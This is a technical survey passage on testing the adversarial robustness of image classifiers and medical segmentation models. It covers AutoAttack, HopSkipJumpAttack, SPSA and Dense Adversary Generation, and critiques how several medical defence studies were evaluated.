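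Some researchers want a faster test. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with different components removed, on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. For three adversarially trained models, the two AutoPGD attacks broke almost all the images that the full AutoAttack broke. On one of these models, they broke 32.2% of the images in 556 seconds, and adding FAB and Square Attack raised the time to 2,449 seconds without breaking any more. But on a fourth model, whose defence hides its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Leaving out Square Attack is therefore risky, because an evaluator usually does not know in advance whether a new defence hides its gradients.

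*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) introduces the MIFPE loss to reduce the rounding problem, and compares it with the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses in 100-iteration PGD. *Auto-ART* describes RDI, which measures how well a model separates the classes in its internal features and is about 30 times faster than PGD. Unlike an attack, RDI does not search for adversarial examples, so it does not give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

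### Tasks with two or three classes

A two-class model has no third-highest logit, so the DLR loss is undefined. Using the second-highest logit instead would make the numerator and denominator equal for every correctly classified image, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

No other formula can give a two-class loss with the same properties. Let d be the true class's logit minus the other class's. If adding the same number to both logits leaves the loss unchanged, the loss can depend only on d. If rescaling the logits also leaves it unchanged, it can depend only on whether d is positive, negative or zero, which stays the same until the image reaches the decision boundary.

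Losing DLR does little harm if the evaluator replaces it with a suitable loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient simplifies to −(1 − p_y)∇d, and the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss is −∇d. These gradients point in the same direction, and AutoPGD uses only the direction. Both losses also rise whenever d falls, so the checkpoints lead to the same decisions. The two versions of AutoPGD should therefore take identical steps from the same starting point until rounding makes the cross-entropy gradient unreliable. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids that problem at ordinary logit scales, so it is the natural choice.

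With three classes, the untargeted DLR loss works, but the targeted form does not because it needs four logits. FAB and Square Attack work with two or three classes, provided that FAB is not set to target more wrong classes than exist.

The software does not make these substitutions automatically. The Torchattacks code for targeted AutoPGD reads the third- and fourth-highest logits without checking that they exist, so with two or three classes it should stop with an error. It also assumes ten classes unless the user specifies another number. With that default, on a four-grade retinopathy task, it would attack the three wrong grades and then stop with an error when it tried to target a fourth, unless every image had already been misclassified. The test could therefore finish on a weak model but crash on a robust one. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of questions about open-source software,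 lists a user's question about AutoAttack in binary classification as still open.

The official AutoAttack code has included automatic checks since September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. One check compares the number of classes with the attacks the user selected, but the code does not then choose a suitable loss.

A more serious problem can occur without an error message. Many two-class medical models output a single number, with a positive value meaning disease. Torchattacks is designed for models with one logit per class and takes the highest as the prediction, so with only one logit it would always predict class 0. It would skip images labelled 1 as already misclassified, and it could never change the prediction for the others. AutoPGD with its default loss would return every image unaltered, and the researcher would report clean accuracy as robust accuracy.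 Adding a second logit fixed at 0 solves this, because the higher of the two then matches the model's original decision.

For a two-class task, the name "AutoAttack" is not enough to identify the test, because the standard four-attack version cannot run unchanged on two classes. Dong and colleagues' benchmark includes one such task, on retinal images. HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a guide to a software testing toolkit, uses the name for an ensemble of attacks that the user selects. A medical paper therefore needs to list the attacks and losses used, and the number of target classes.

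### Images with several labels

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and a multi-label model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. AutoPGD's step-size rule still works for such a model because it needs only a loss and its gradient. The sum of the two-class losses for all the diseases usually replaces cross-entropy.

DLR is unsuitable for a multi-label model even when there are enough logits. It compares the true class's logit with the highest other logit, but a multi-label model decides each finding separately by comparing its logit with its own threshold, usually zero. Raising the logit for pneumonia above the one for an enlarged heart may therefore change neither prediction. Adding the same number to every logit can change many predictions but leaves DLR unchanged.

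Standard software has the same limitation. The AutoPGD code in Torchattacks accepts only one label per image. Tondi, Pancino and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, also note that existing targeted attacks concentrate on models that choose a single class.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as a successful attack. If a model gets all 14 findings right on every image and an attack changes one answer per image, accuracy averaged over the findings is still 92.9%, but no image has every finding correct. The average could hide a serious error if the attack always removes the same disease. An evaluator who cares about one disease can attack its logit alone, which turns the problem back into a two-class task.

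### SEViT: AutoPGD on X-rays and retinal photographs

The one medical defence study that lists AutoPGD by name used two-class tasks. In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) defended a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of blocks. They had noticed that adversarial changes affect the later blocks much more than the early ones, so they trained a small classifier on the output of each of the first five blocks. SEViT takes a majority vote among these five classifiers and the original transformer.

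They tested it on 7,000 chest X-rays, labelled normal or tuberculosis, and on 3,662 retinal photographs, whose five grades they reduced to normal or diabetic retinopathy. They set aside 10% of the X-rays and 20% of the retinal images for testing. They ran AutoPGD at L∞ budgets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with default values for its other settings. The loss was probably cross-entropy, because DLR cannot be used with only two classes.

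On the retinal images, the results were as follows.

| Model | Clean | AutoPGD, ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 97.64% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SEViT | 85.62% | 77.36% | 78.33% | 79.03% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy by 12 points but appears to prevent most of the damage. However, the attacker had access only to the original transformer and did not know about the five added classifiers. AutoPGD therefore searched for images that fooled the transformer, and Almalik and colleagues then gave those images to SEViT. This is a transferred attack as defined here, even though the two models share their early blocks.

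The attack seems to have missed adversarial examples, because SEViT's accuracy rose slightly as the budget increased, which true robust accuracy cannot do. AutoPGD had already fooled the transformer on every retinal image at the smallest budget, so neither a stronger attack on the transformer nor the missing DLR loss could have improved that result. The attack lacked a loss that included SEViT's other five votes.

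A second experiment used the transformer and a random selection of the added classifiers. With four added classifiers, accuracy on the X-rays at a budget of 0.03 was 88.26% under PGD, 86.75% under the Basic Iterative Method and 87.30% under AutoPGD. AutoPGD's automatic step size gave it no clear advantage over the simpler attacks. With only one added classifier, AutoPGD reduced accuracy to 60.1%, which suggests that much of the protection came from having more voting classifiers that the attacker had not targeted.

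SEViT can also flag an image as adversarial when its classifiers disagree. The average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, was 0.93 for PGD, Basic Iterative Method, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner images that had fooled the transformer. This test has the same weakness, because the attacker did not try to keep the classifiers in agreement.

Almalik and colleagues left testing SEViT against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence to future work. Later studies still built on the design, including *SEDA* (2023), which adds distillation and adversarial training for chest X-rays, and *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023), which uses SEViT as its baseline.

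## How is a model tested when its gradients are unusable?

AutoPGD, like every gradient-based attack, needs a useful gradient, which some models don't have. Random forests, networks of on-off units and classifiers that first compress their input as a JPEG have outputs that change in jumps, so the derivative is zero or undefined at almost every image. An evaluator can still test these models with attacks that query them. HopSkipJumpAttack uses only the predicted labels, while SPSA and Square Attack use the output scores.

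### How HopSkipJumpAttack works

A predicted label usually reveals little, because a small change to the image leaves it the same. *RayS* (2020) points out that an attacker who sees only labels finds useful information only near the decision boundary, where tiny changes flip the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore designed a search that keeps returning to the boundary. For an untargeted attack on an image x in the L2 norm, it runs as follows:

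1. Find a starting image that the model misclassifies. The usual method mixes more and more random noise into x until the label changes.
2. Blend the misclassified image with x and use binary search to find a point xₜ just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Query the labels of random points around xₜ, and use them to estimate which direction leads deeper into the misclassified region.
4. Take a step in that direction. Its length is the distance from x to xₜ divided by √t, where t is the iteration number. If the model classifies the new point correctly, halve the step until it does not.
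5. Go back to step 2 with the new point.

The step in stage 4 does not have to bring the image closer to x. The next binary search reduces the distance by moving the image back towards x along a better line.

To estimate the direction, let φ(x′) be +1 if the model misclassifies x′ and −1 if it does not. The attack draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and computes

ĝ = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b ( φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄ ) u_b,

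where δ is a small distance and φ̄ is the average of the B values of φ. Directions that lead to an error count positively and the others negatively. Subtracting φ̄ corrects for a point that is not exactly on the boundary. If 70 of 100 random points are misclassified, φ̄ is 0.4, so each of the 70 gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the other 30 a weight of −1.4. The number of random points starts at 100 and grows with √t.

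Chen and colleagues proved that the average estimate approaches the true gradient direction as δ shrinks, if the model's scores vary smoothly near the boundary. They also proved that a version of the search that uses exact gradients converges to a stationary point, which may not be the nearest adversarial example. Neither proof covers a model whose output changes in jumps.

### A distance that depends on the number of queries

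Like the original Carlini-Wagner attack, HopSkipJumpAttack has no perturbation budget and returns an upper bound on the minimum distortion. The bound tightens as the search continues. Chen and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and compared HopSkipJumpAttack with two earlier decision-based attacks. The table gives the median L2 distance.

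| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The largest distance is 44 times the smallest, even though the model is the same throughout. HopSkipJumpAttack had still not converged after 25,000 queries. A distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of queries.

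Accuracy at a fixed budget has the same problem. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual rule that an attack counts as failed if it finds no valid example within its allotted queries. Allowing fewer queries therefore produces more failed attacks and a higher accuracy.

The starting image also matters. Chen and colleagues started their targeted attacks from an arbitrary image of the target class, and suggested that this may trap the search in a poor local minimum.

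### The case for label-only attacks

A label-only attack can find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Chen and colleagues tested a random forest on handwritten digits after converting every pixel to 0 or 1. With a conversion threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96% of the images using 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, its median distance reached 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000.

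On a network protected by defensive distillation, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 99% of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 50,000 queries. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% at the same distance, compared with 7.4% for the Basic Iterative Method, which had full access to the gradients. Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJumpAttack as a first test of any new defence.

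*Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives another reason to include a decision-based attack. ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient pixel by pixel, found no adversarial examples against the defence. HopSkipJumpAttack, which is decision-based, found them at an average L2 distance of 3.43, compared with 2.08 for an adversarially trained model and 0.31 for an undefended one.

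A defence can also obstruct a label-only attack without making the model robust. Chen and colleagues note that HopSkipJumpAttack may fail if the system limits queries near the boundary or returns "unknown" when its confidence is low. Random outputs blur the boundary and slow the binary search. *PredCoin* (2021) presents a defence aimed specifically at label-only query attacks, so a HopSkipJumpAttack distance may not be close to the minimum even when there is no gradient masking.

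### SPSA and the danger of weak attacks

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient from differences in the model's scores. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, moves every pixel at once in the directions v and −v, and computes

g = ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / (2δ) · v.

Here f is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the attack tries to push f below zero. For a smooth f, the fraction is approximately the sum, over all pixels j, of vⱼ times the slope for pixel j. Multiplying by vᵢ leaves the slope for pixel i plus terms with random signs, which cancel when the attack averages over many vectors. The attack then takes a step and projects the image back into the budget, as PGD does.

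The average needs many vectors because an image has many pixels. With n vectors and d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly 1/√(1 + d/n). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine is 0.04 with 256 vectors and 0.23 with 8,192.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, measured the effect of batch size on SPSA by attacking an undefended ImageNet model with 75% clean accuracy, using a perturbation budget of 2/255. The model's accuracy under attack was 29% with a batch size of 256, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. Researchers who used only the smallest batch could therefore report 29% robust accuracy for a model with no defence.

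Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to support a broader argument that designers who test against a fixed attack can end up aiming to defeat that attack instead of making the model robust. A model can meet this substitute target just by making its adversarial examples hard to find. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. An evaluator cannot compute this gap, but can ask in advance whether the chosen attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. A gradient attack often would not find them on a model without gradients, nor would a transferred attack on a model with extra processing steps.

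They then attacked defences that they expected to be obscure. JPEG compression had kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet under transferred attacks, but SPSA reduced this to 0%. PixelDefend uses an image generator to clean the input. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to about 10% with perturbations of up to 8/255, although they could test it on only 100 images.

*GenAttack* (2018) claims that many black-box attacks based on gradient estimates cannot be applied directly to a model with a non-differentiable input step. The JPEG result also qualifies this claim. SPSA compares images a finite distance apart, so it can detect jumps that a derivative misses.

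SPSA is a weaker attack than PGD when gradients are usable. An adversarially trained model had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA is mainly useful for checking whether a defence obscures gradients. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that defences which give more weight to important training images tend not to improve accuracy under SPSA, and attributed their apparent gains to obscured gradients.

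### Sign-activation networks on medical images

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks based on Stochastic Descent Sign Activation Networks* (Yang, Shih and Roshan, 2022) relied more on HopSkipJumpAttack than any other medical study. Its networks use sign units, which do not provide the gradients that ordinary training needs. The researchers therefore used stochastic coordinate descent, which changes a few weights at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the loss. Each defended model is a majority vote over 100 training runs.

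The three versions tested were SCD01, which counts classification errors directly (the 01 loss); SCDCE, which uses cross-entropy in the final unit; and SCDCEBNN, which also restricts the weights to two values. The comparison models were a small network with sigmoid units (MLP), two convolutional networks (LeNet and ResNet-18) and a random forest.

The models classified brain MRI slices from BraTS18 as normal or abnormal, chest X-rays as healthy or showing pneumonia, and colorectal histopathology images as one of two tissue types. All images were 96 by 96 pixels. Every model had a clean accuracy of at least 95% on the MRI slices, 88% on the X-rays and 99% on the histopathology images.

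Yang and colleagues attacked five random images from each dataset. They ran HopSkipJumpAttack ten times per image, with up to 100 iterations per run, and kept the smallest L2 distance. If they used the default batch sizes, each run needed about 67,000 queries. They tested so few images because each one typically took several hours.

The printed averages for BraTS18 do not match the distances listed for the individual images, so the table gives both. The X-ray and histopathology columns use the individual distances.

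| Model | BraTS18, printed | BraTS18, recomputed | X-ray | Histopathology | All, printed | All, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCD01 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 23.1 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| SCDCE | 12.2 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| SCDCEBNN | 13.7 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 33.4 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| MLP | 4.4 | 4.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| LeNet | 8.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 22.8 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
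| Random forest | 2.8 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 |

After the corrections, SCDCE is ahead of SCDCEBNN on BraTS18 and, by a negligible margin, overall. The SCD01 average for histopathology also falls from the printed 24.1 to 23.1, level with the undefended ResNet-18.

The individual distances may contain errors, which recomputing the averages cannot fix. On the last two BraTS18 images, three pairs of models have matching distances to two decimal places. One pair is SCDCEBNN and the random forest, both at 3.33, although SCDCEBNN's distances on the first three images were between 15 and 24.

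### What five images can support

Five images are too few to rank models on one dataset. Even if two models were equally likely to have the larger distance on each image, one of them would have it on all five in 1 of 16 comparisons. On the X-rays, SCDCE's distances were on average 1.2 larger than the MLP's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 4.5. Distances also vary more between images than between models. On one histopathology image, all seven distances are below 10, while on another, six of the seven are above 30.

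SCDCE had a larger distance than each of the four comparison models on at least 13 of the 15 images. That would be unlikely if both models in each comparison were equally likely to have the larger distance, so HopSkipJumpAttack seems to return larger distances for SCDCE.

The size of the advantage is much less certain, because histopathology dominates the pooled mean. It supplies 90% of ResNet-18's total distance and more than half of the total for each sign network. ResNet-18 and the MLP have similar averages across all 15 images, at 8.6 and 8.9, but without histopathology the averages are 1.3 and 9.2. Removing histopathology also reduces SCD01's lead over the MLP from 5.2 to 0.4. The three datasets need separate results, especially since L2 distances tend to grow with the number of values in an image and the histopathology images are in colour.

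In an earlier conference paper, *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, the same group (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested more examples of another kind of data, attacking 37 heart recordings from one dataset and 21 from another. SCDCE had the largest average distance on the second dataset. On the first, it tied with a convolutional network, and the random forest did better than both.

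### A larger distance or a harder search?

Because each distance is only an upper bound, the model with the larger distance could still have the closer adversarial example.

The search is likely to be harder on a sign network because the network's boundary consists of many flat pieces, each set by one hidden unit. The labels of nearby points can reveal the direction of the current piece, but that direction may stop being useful as soon as the search crosses a corner onto the next piece.

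In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) attacked one CIFAR-10 image with two decision-based methods. Boundary Attack gave an L2 distance of 10.58 for the sign network and 1.33 for the sigmoid network, a ratio of 8. HopSkipJumpAttack reduced the distances to 2.21 and 0.44, a ratio of 5. The better search reduced the sign network's advantage, and a still better one might reduce it further.

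Xue and colleagues found that the relative distances on one image were the same with limits of 10, 100 and 500 iterations. Yang and colleagues found that distances on one image levelled off after 90 iterations, though a search can level off at a local minimum.

The ten runs may not have helped much with this. Yang, Yang and colleagues started all ten from the same misclassified image, because some models did not misclassify random starting points. The 2022 paper instead describes a pool of 1,000 random points, but its histopathology distances match those from 2020, so they probably came from the fixed starting image. The two papers also describe the tissues in these images differently, as mucosa and fat in 2020 and as mucosal glands and immune cells in 2022.

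The undefended ResNet-18's average distance of 23.1 on histopathology is the clearest warning. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as in the group's CIFAR-10 work, this is a typical change of about 35 out of 255 in every colour value. Fooling an undefended network seldom takes such a large change, although two very different tissue types may be hard to confuse. The search probably stopped far from the minimum. A Carlini-Wagner attack on the same five images could have tested this quickly, because ResNet-18 has usable gradients.

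### The transfer test and later white-box results

Yang and colleagues also tested each model on the adversarial images made for the others. SCD01 and SCDCE each classified 88.89% correctly, SCDCEBNN 85.19%, the MLP and LeNet 81.48% each, the random forest 57.14% and ResNet-18 38.89%. These percentages seem to be based on different numbers of images. For example, 38.89% fits 7 of 18, 81.48% fits 22 of 27 and 57.14% fits 4 of 7.

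The test also favours the sign networks. HopSkipJumpAttack stops just past the target model's decision boundary, so its images contain larger changes when that boundary is farther from the original image. The comparison models had to classify the heavily altered images made for the sign networks, while each sign network received many images with much smaller changes. A fair comparison would test every model on images with changes of the same size.

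Yang and colleagues called for white-box tests and more images. Xue and Roshan (2023) later ran PGD on four kinds of network in 45 two-class CIFAR-10 tasks (*Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks*). Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for three networks but only to 31% for the sign network with 01 loss, and they concluded that the 01 loss provides the defence. The medical distances suggest the opposite, since SCD01, the version with 01 loss, had the smallest average of the three sign networks on every dataset. The data and architectures differ, but the 01 loss may hide gradients from PGD without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images, which would explain both results.

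Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, offer a similar explanation for text classifiers. Their sign networks resisted a score-based attack partly because the networks' probabilities, which came from counting votes, were not informative enough to guide the attack.

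## How is a segmentation defence tested?

The attacks described so far try to change one label per image. An attack on a segmentation model has to change many pixel labels with a single perturbation, and a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 of them. Each label depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so a change that makes one label wrong may move the prediction for another pixel back towards the correct label.

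The evaluator also has to choose a measure of damage. Most medical papers use the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. Others use intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap divided by the combined area of the two regions. Pixel accuracy can stay high even when the segmentation is badly wrong. Suppose a lesion fills 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image and the model outlines it perfectly. If an attack erases the lesion from the output, Dice falls to 0. If the attack instead adds a false lesion of the same size, Dice falls to 0.67. Pixel accuracy is 99% in both cases.

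A defence's true score at budget ε is the lowest Dice that any permitted change to an image can cause, averaged over the test images. An attack gives only an upper bound on this score, as it does for robust accuracy.

Most evaluations use attacks meant to make the segmentation as bad as possible, but some attacks aim for a particular wrong outline. Dong and colleagues describe a study by Bortsova and colleagues (2021) in which an attack made chest X-ray models segment a heart symbol. Liu and colleagues (2020) used the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack, which also aims for a chosen mask, to test a defence based on JPEG compression.

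### How Dense Adversary Generation works

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For segmentation, it works as follows:

1. Give every class a wrong target class, chosen at random for each image. All pixels of a dog might get the target "train", for example.
2. Find the active set T, which contains the pixels that the model still labels correctly.
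3. For each pixel n in T, take the logit of its target class tₙ minus the logit of its true class yₙ. Add up the gradients of these differences with respect to the image: r = Σₙ∈T ∇ₓ( z_tₙ − z_yₙ ).
4. Rescale r so that its largest entry is γ = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when T is empty or after 200 iterations.

A pixel leaves the active set as soon as its label is wrong, even if the label is not the intended target. It returns to the set if a later step makes its label correct again. The attack therefore concentrates on the pixels that are still labelled correctly.

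Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 everyday photographs. It reduced the mean IoU of one segmentation network from 65.49% to 4.09% after an average of 54 iterations. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same perturbations kept their size but left mean IoU at 65.47%, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbations.

When a medical segmentation task has only two classes, lesion and background, step 1 involves no random choice because each pixel has only one possible wrong label. Xie and colleagues excluded background pixels from the attack for simplicity. On a scan with one kind of lesion, that version of DAG would be aimed at erasing the lesion, never at creating a false one. Researchers testing medical images therefore need to report which version they ran.

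### The missing budget

The original DAG limits the size of each step but not the total change. Two hundred steps of 0.5 could move a pixel value by 100 out of 255. An average run of 54 steps could move it by 27, more than three times the common budget of 8/255.

The changes that Xie and colleagues measured were much smaller. They reported "perceptibility", the root mean square length of the change in a pixel's three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.0029 for the network above, equivalent to a typical change of about 0.4 out of 255 in each colour value. However, perceptibility is an average over the image, while an L∞ budget limits the largest change. For one example, they state only that the largest change was less than 10 out of 255, so it may have exceeded a limit of 8. A DAG result therefore cannot go in the same column of a results table as PGD at 8/255 unless the evaluator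 measures the largest change or adds PGD's projection step to keep it within the limit.

The step size also depends on the pixel scale. MRI has no standard intensity range, and researchers often rescale the scans. If they rescale intensities to between 0 and 1 but keep γ at 0.5, a single step can cover half the range.

When an attack has no perturbation budget, the size of the perturbation is more informative than the remaining Dice. DAG changed all its target pixels within the iteration limit on more than 99% of the photographs, so it will bring the Dice of most undefended models close to zero. If a defended model keeps a high Dice, it may need a larger change than DAG can produce in 200 steps, or the evaluator may have run DAG on the undefended model and then passed the finished images through the defence.

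### Two medical defences tested with DAG

*Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging* (Park, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to protect a brain MRI model without changing it. The defence converts each image to the frequency domain, where a detector checks the reconstruction error for signs of an attack. A second network, the reformer, is then meant to bring the image closer to a normal scan before segmentation.

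Park and colleagues present the defence as usable with any deep learning model and independent of the attack. Showing that it is independent of the attack requires tests with several attacks, but Dong and colleagues list only DAG for this study. Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect, so a detector that recognises ordinary DAG images might do much worse against a version of DAG that stopped at 1/255. DAG's loss also has no term for avoiding detection, so the standard attack is not designed to evade the detector.

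Le, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Defending Mechanism Against Image Attacking on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, put a denoising network in front of the segmentation model. They say their defence is the first to protect segmentation models with a transformer, whereas Dong and colleagues describe it as a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the paper cites Uformer, a U-shaped transformer for restoring images. The abstract reports high scores and better results than other strong methods, but gives no Dice figures. Dong and colleagues list DAG and I-FGSM as the attacks used to test the defence.

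Both attacks use gradients, so neither is a good check for gradient masking by the denoiser. The survey by Dong and colleagues describes two gradient-free attacks on medical segmentation. Cui and colleagues (2021) use an evolutionary search to alter about 1% of the pixels, and Li and colleagues (2022) adapted Square Attack to segmentation. None of the defence studies in the survey's table lists either attack.

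### AutoAttack on three-dimensional scans

*Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez, 2021) adapts all four parts of AutoAttack to CT and MRI volumes. It uses the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which has ten tasks and 2,633 volumes in total. The attacks compute their losses at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

AutoAttack requires a criterion for a successful attack, which is obvious for a classifier but not for a segmentation model. Daza and colleagues count an attack as successful when the Dice for a volume falls below half the average clean Dice for that task. If the average is 0.90, an attack that lowers a patient's Dice from 0.90 to 0.46 counts as a failure, even though the outline may be useless to a surgeon. With the same average, a volume with a clean Dice of 0.40 meets the criterion before it is attacked. The threshold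 also varies with the task, because the average clean Dice does. For their own model, ROG, that average ranged from 0.36 to 0.91 on the benchmark's leaderboard, which would put the thresholds between 0.18 and about 0.46.

On an undefended version of ROG, AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss was a stronger attack than ordinary PGD. The area under the curve of Dice against ε was 0.30 for AutoPGD and 0.48 for PGD. Earlier segmentation papers that relied on PGD therefore probably overestimated robustness.

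Some of this gap may come from the small number of iterations. Daza and colleagues ran AutoPGD for only five iterations in their main tests, compared with 100 in the standard AutoAttack. If PGD also had five iterations and a step size of 1/255, it could move at most 5/255, even with a larger budget. AutoPGD's first step is long enough to cross the whole permitted range. But five iterations give AutoPGD almost no chance to adjust its step size, so the scores under AutoPGD may also be well above the true minimum. Their supplementary tests at 8/255 used up to 20 iterations, which is still a short run.

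Among AutoAttack's other components, Square Attack consistently found adversarial examples but took much more computing time. FAB found none, which left the ensemble with three working attacks. FAB's failure is not evidence that the models are robust, because AutoPGD easily damaged them. Daza and colleagues suspect that FAB's straight-line approximation of the decision boundary does not suit segmentation. This is plausible because the boundary in their test is the point where Dice crosses a threshold, which depends on many thousands of voxels.

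The DLR loss needs at least three classes, but some of the ten tasks, such as segmenting the left atrium of the heart, have only one structure and the background. The main text does not explain how AutoPGD with DLR ran on these tasks.

Daza and colleagues defended ROG with "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation because it reuses each gradient calculation to update both the model and the perturbation. In most tasks, this improved Dice under attack without a large loss on clean scans, and it helped most with large structures such as the liver. They also attacked nnU-Net, the winner of the original competition. On a liver scan at 8/255, nnU-Net's outlines broke up and the tumour disappeared from its segmentation, while ROG's outlines changed little. But nnU-Net had no adversarial training, so the difference could come from ROG's architecture, its training or both. ROG was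 less accurate on clean images, with an average Dice of 0.69 on the leaderboard, compared with 0.75 for nnU-Net.

The name "AutoAttack" is even less specific for segmentation than for two-class classification. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024), a paper on natural images, also uses a version of AutoAttack with a modified loss. Two segmentation papers can therefore report AutoAttack scores that come from different attacks.

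### How the attacker's loss changes the score

Dong and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with three losses on a U-Net that outlines skin lesions. Two of the losses, Dice and IoU, are smooth versions of the Dice and IoU metrics that the attack tries to worsen. The table shows the results at 8/255, with and without adversarial training.

| Attack loss | Undefended, IoU | Undefended, Dice | Adversarially trained, IoU | Adversarially trained, Dice |
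|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.167 | 0.255 | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| IoU loss | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Dice loss | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.594 | 0.694 |

For the undefended model, changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to Dice loss lowered the Dice score from 0.255 to 0.140. With Dice loss, a budget of 4/255 reduced the score to 0.243, which is slightly more damage than cross-entropy did with twice the budget. Using Dice loss added only about 8% to the computing time.

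The figures for IoU loss need some caution. For any region, Dice equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). If both averages cover the same regions, an average IoU of 0.073 allows an average Dice of at most 0.136, but the survey reports 0.193. For the undefended model on lung X-rays, Dice also exceeds the limit implied by IoU at all four budgets when the attack uses IoU loss. The survey may have averaged the two metrics differently, or some figures may be wrong. The results for cross-entropy and Dice loss on the undefended models stay within the limit.

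The gradients help explain why cross-entropy does worse. Let p be the probability the model gives to "lesion" at a pixel inside the lesion. The table shows how strongly such a pixel influences the direction of the next step. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the attack rescales the gradient or uses only its signs.

| Loss | Weight | Still correct, p = 0.9 | Already wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
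| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Dice loss | p(1 − p), times a shared factor | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| DAG | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the pixel that is already wrong has about ten times the influence of the one that is still correct. The attack therefore mostly makes existing errors more confident, which does not change the predicted outline. Dice loss reverses this ratio, and DAG ignores the wrong pixel. This problem does not arise in a classifier, because the attack can stop after the first wrong label.

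The same reasoning fits the results for the adversarially trained model, whose Dice was 0.700 under the cross-entropy attack and 0.694 under the Dice-loss attack. Fewer of its pixels become wrong within the perturbation budget, so the cross-entropy attack wastes less effort on pixels that are already wrong. The difference was larger on lung X-rays, where Dice was 0.887 with cross-entropy and 0.860 with Dice loss. Dong and colleagues tested these segmentation models only with PGD, run on either the model itself or a substitute, so they did not check the scores with a gradient-free attack.

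The losses rank differently for transferred attacks. Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on SegNet, another segmentation network, and tested them on the undefended U-Net. At 8/255, Dice on the skin images was 0.780 with cross-entropy and 0.804 with Dice loss. Cross-entropy's extra push on wrong pixels probably helps here, because an error needs a larger margin to transfer to another model. No single loss is best for every threat model, so an evaluator needs to run several and keep the worst result for each image.

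*Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) tested FGSM attacks with different loss functions on MRI segmentation models from the U-Net family. The attacks worked better with a loss other than the one used in training. A researcher who reuses the training loss may therefore underestimate the damage an attack can do.

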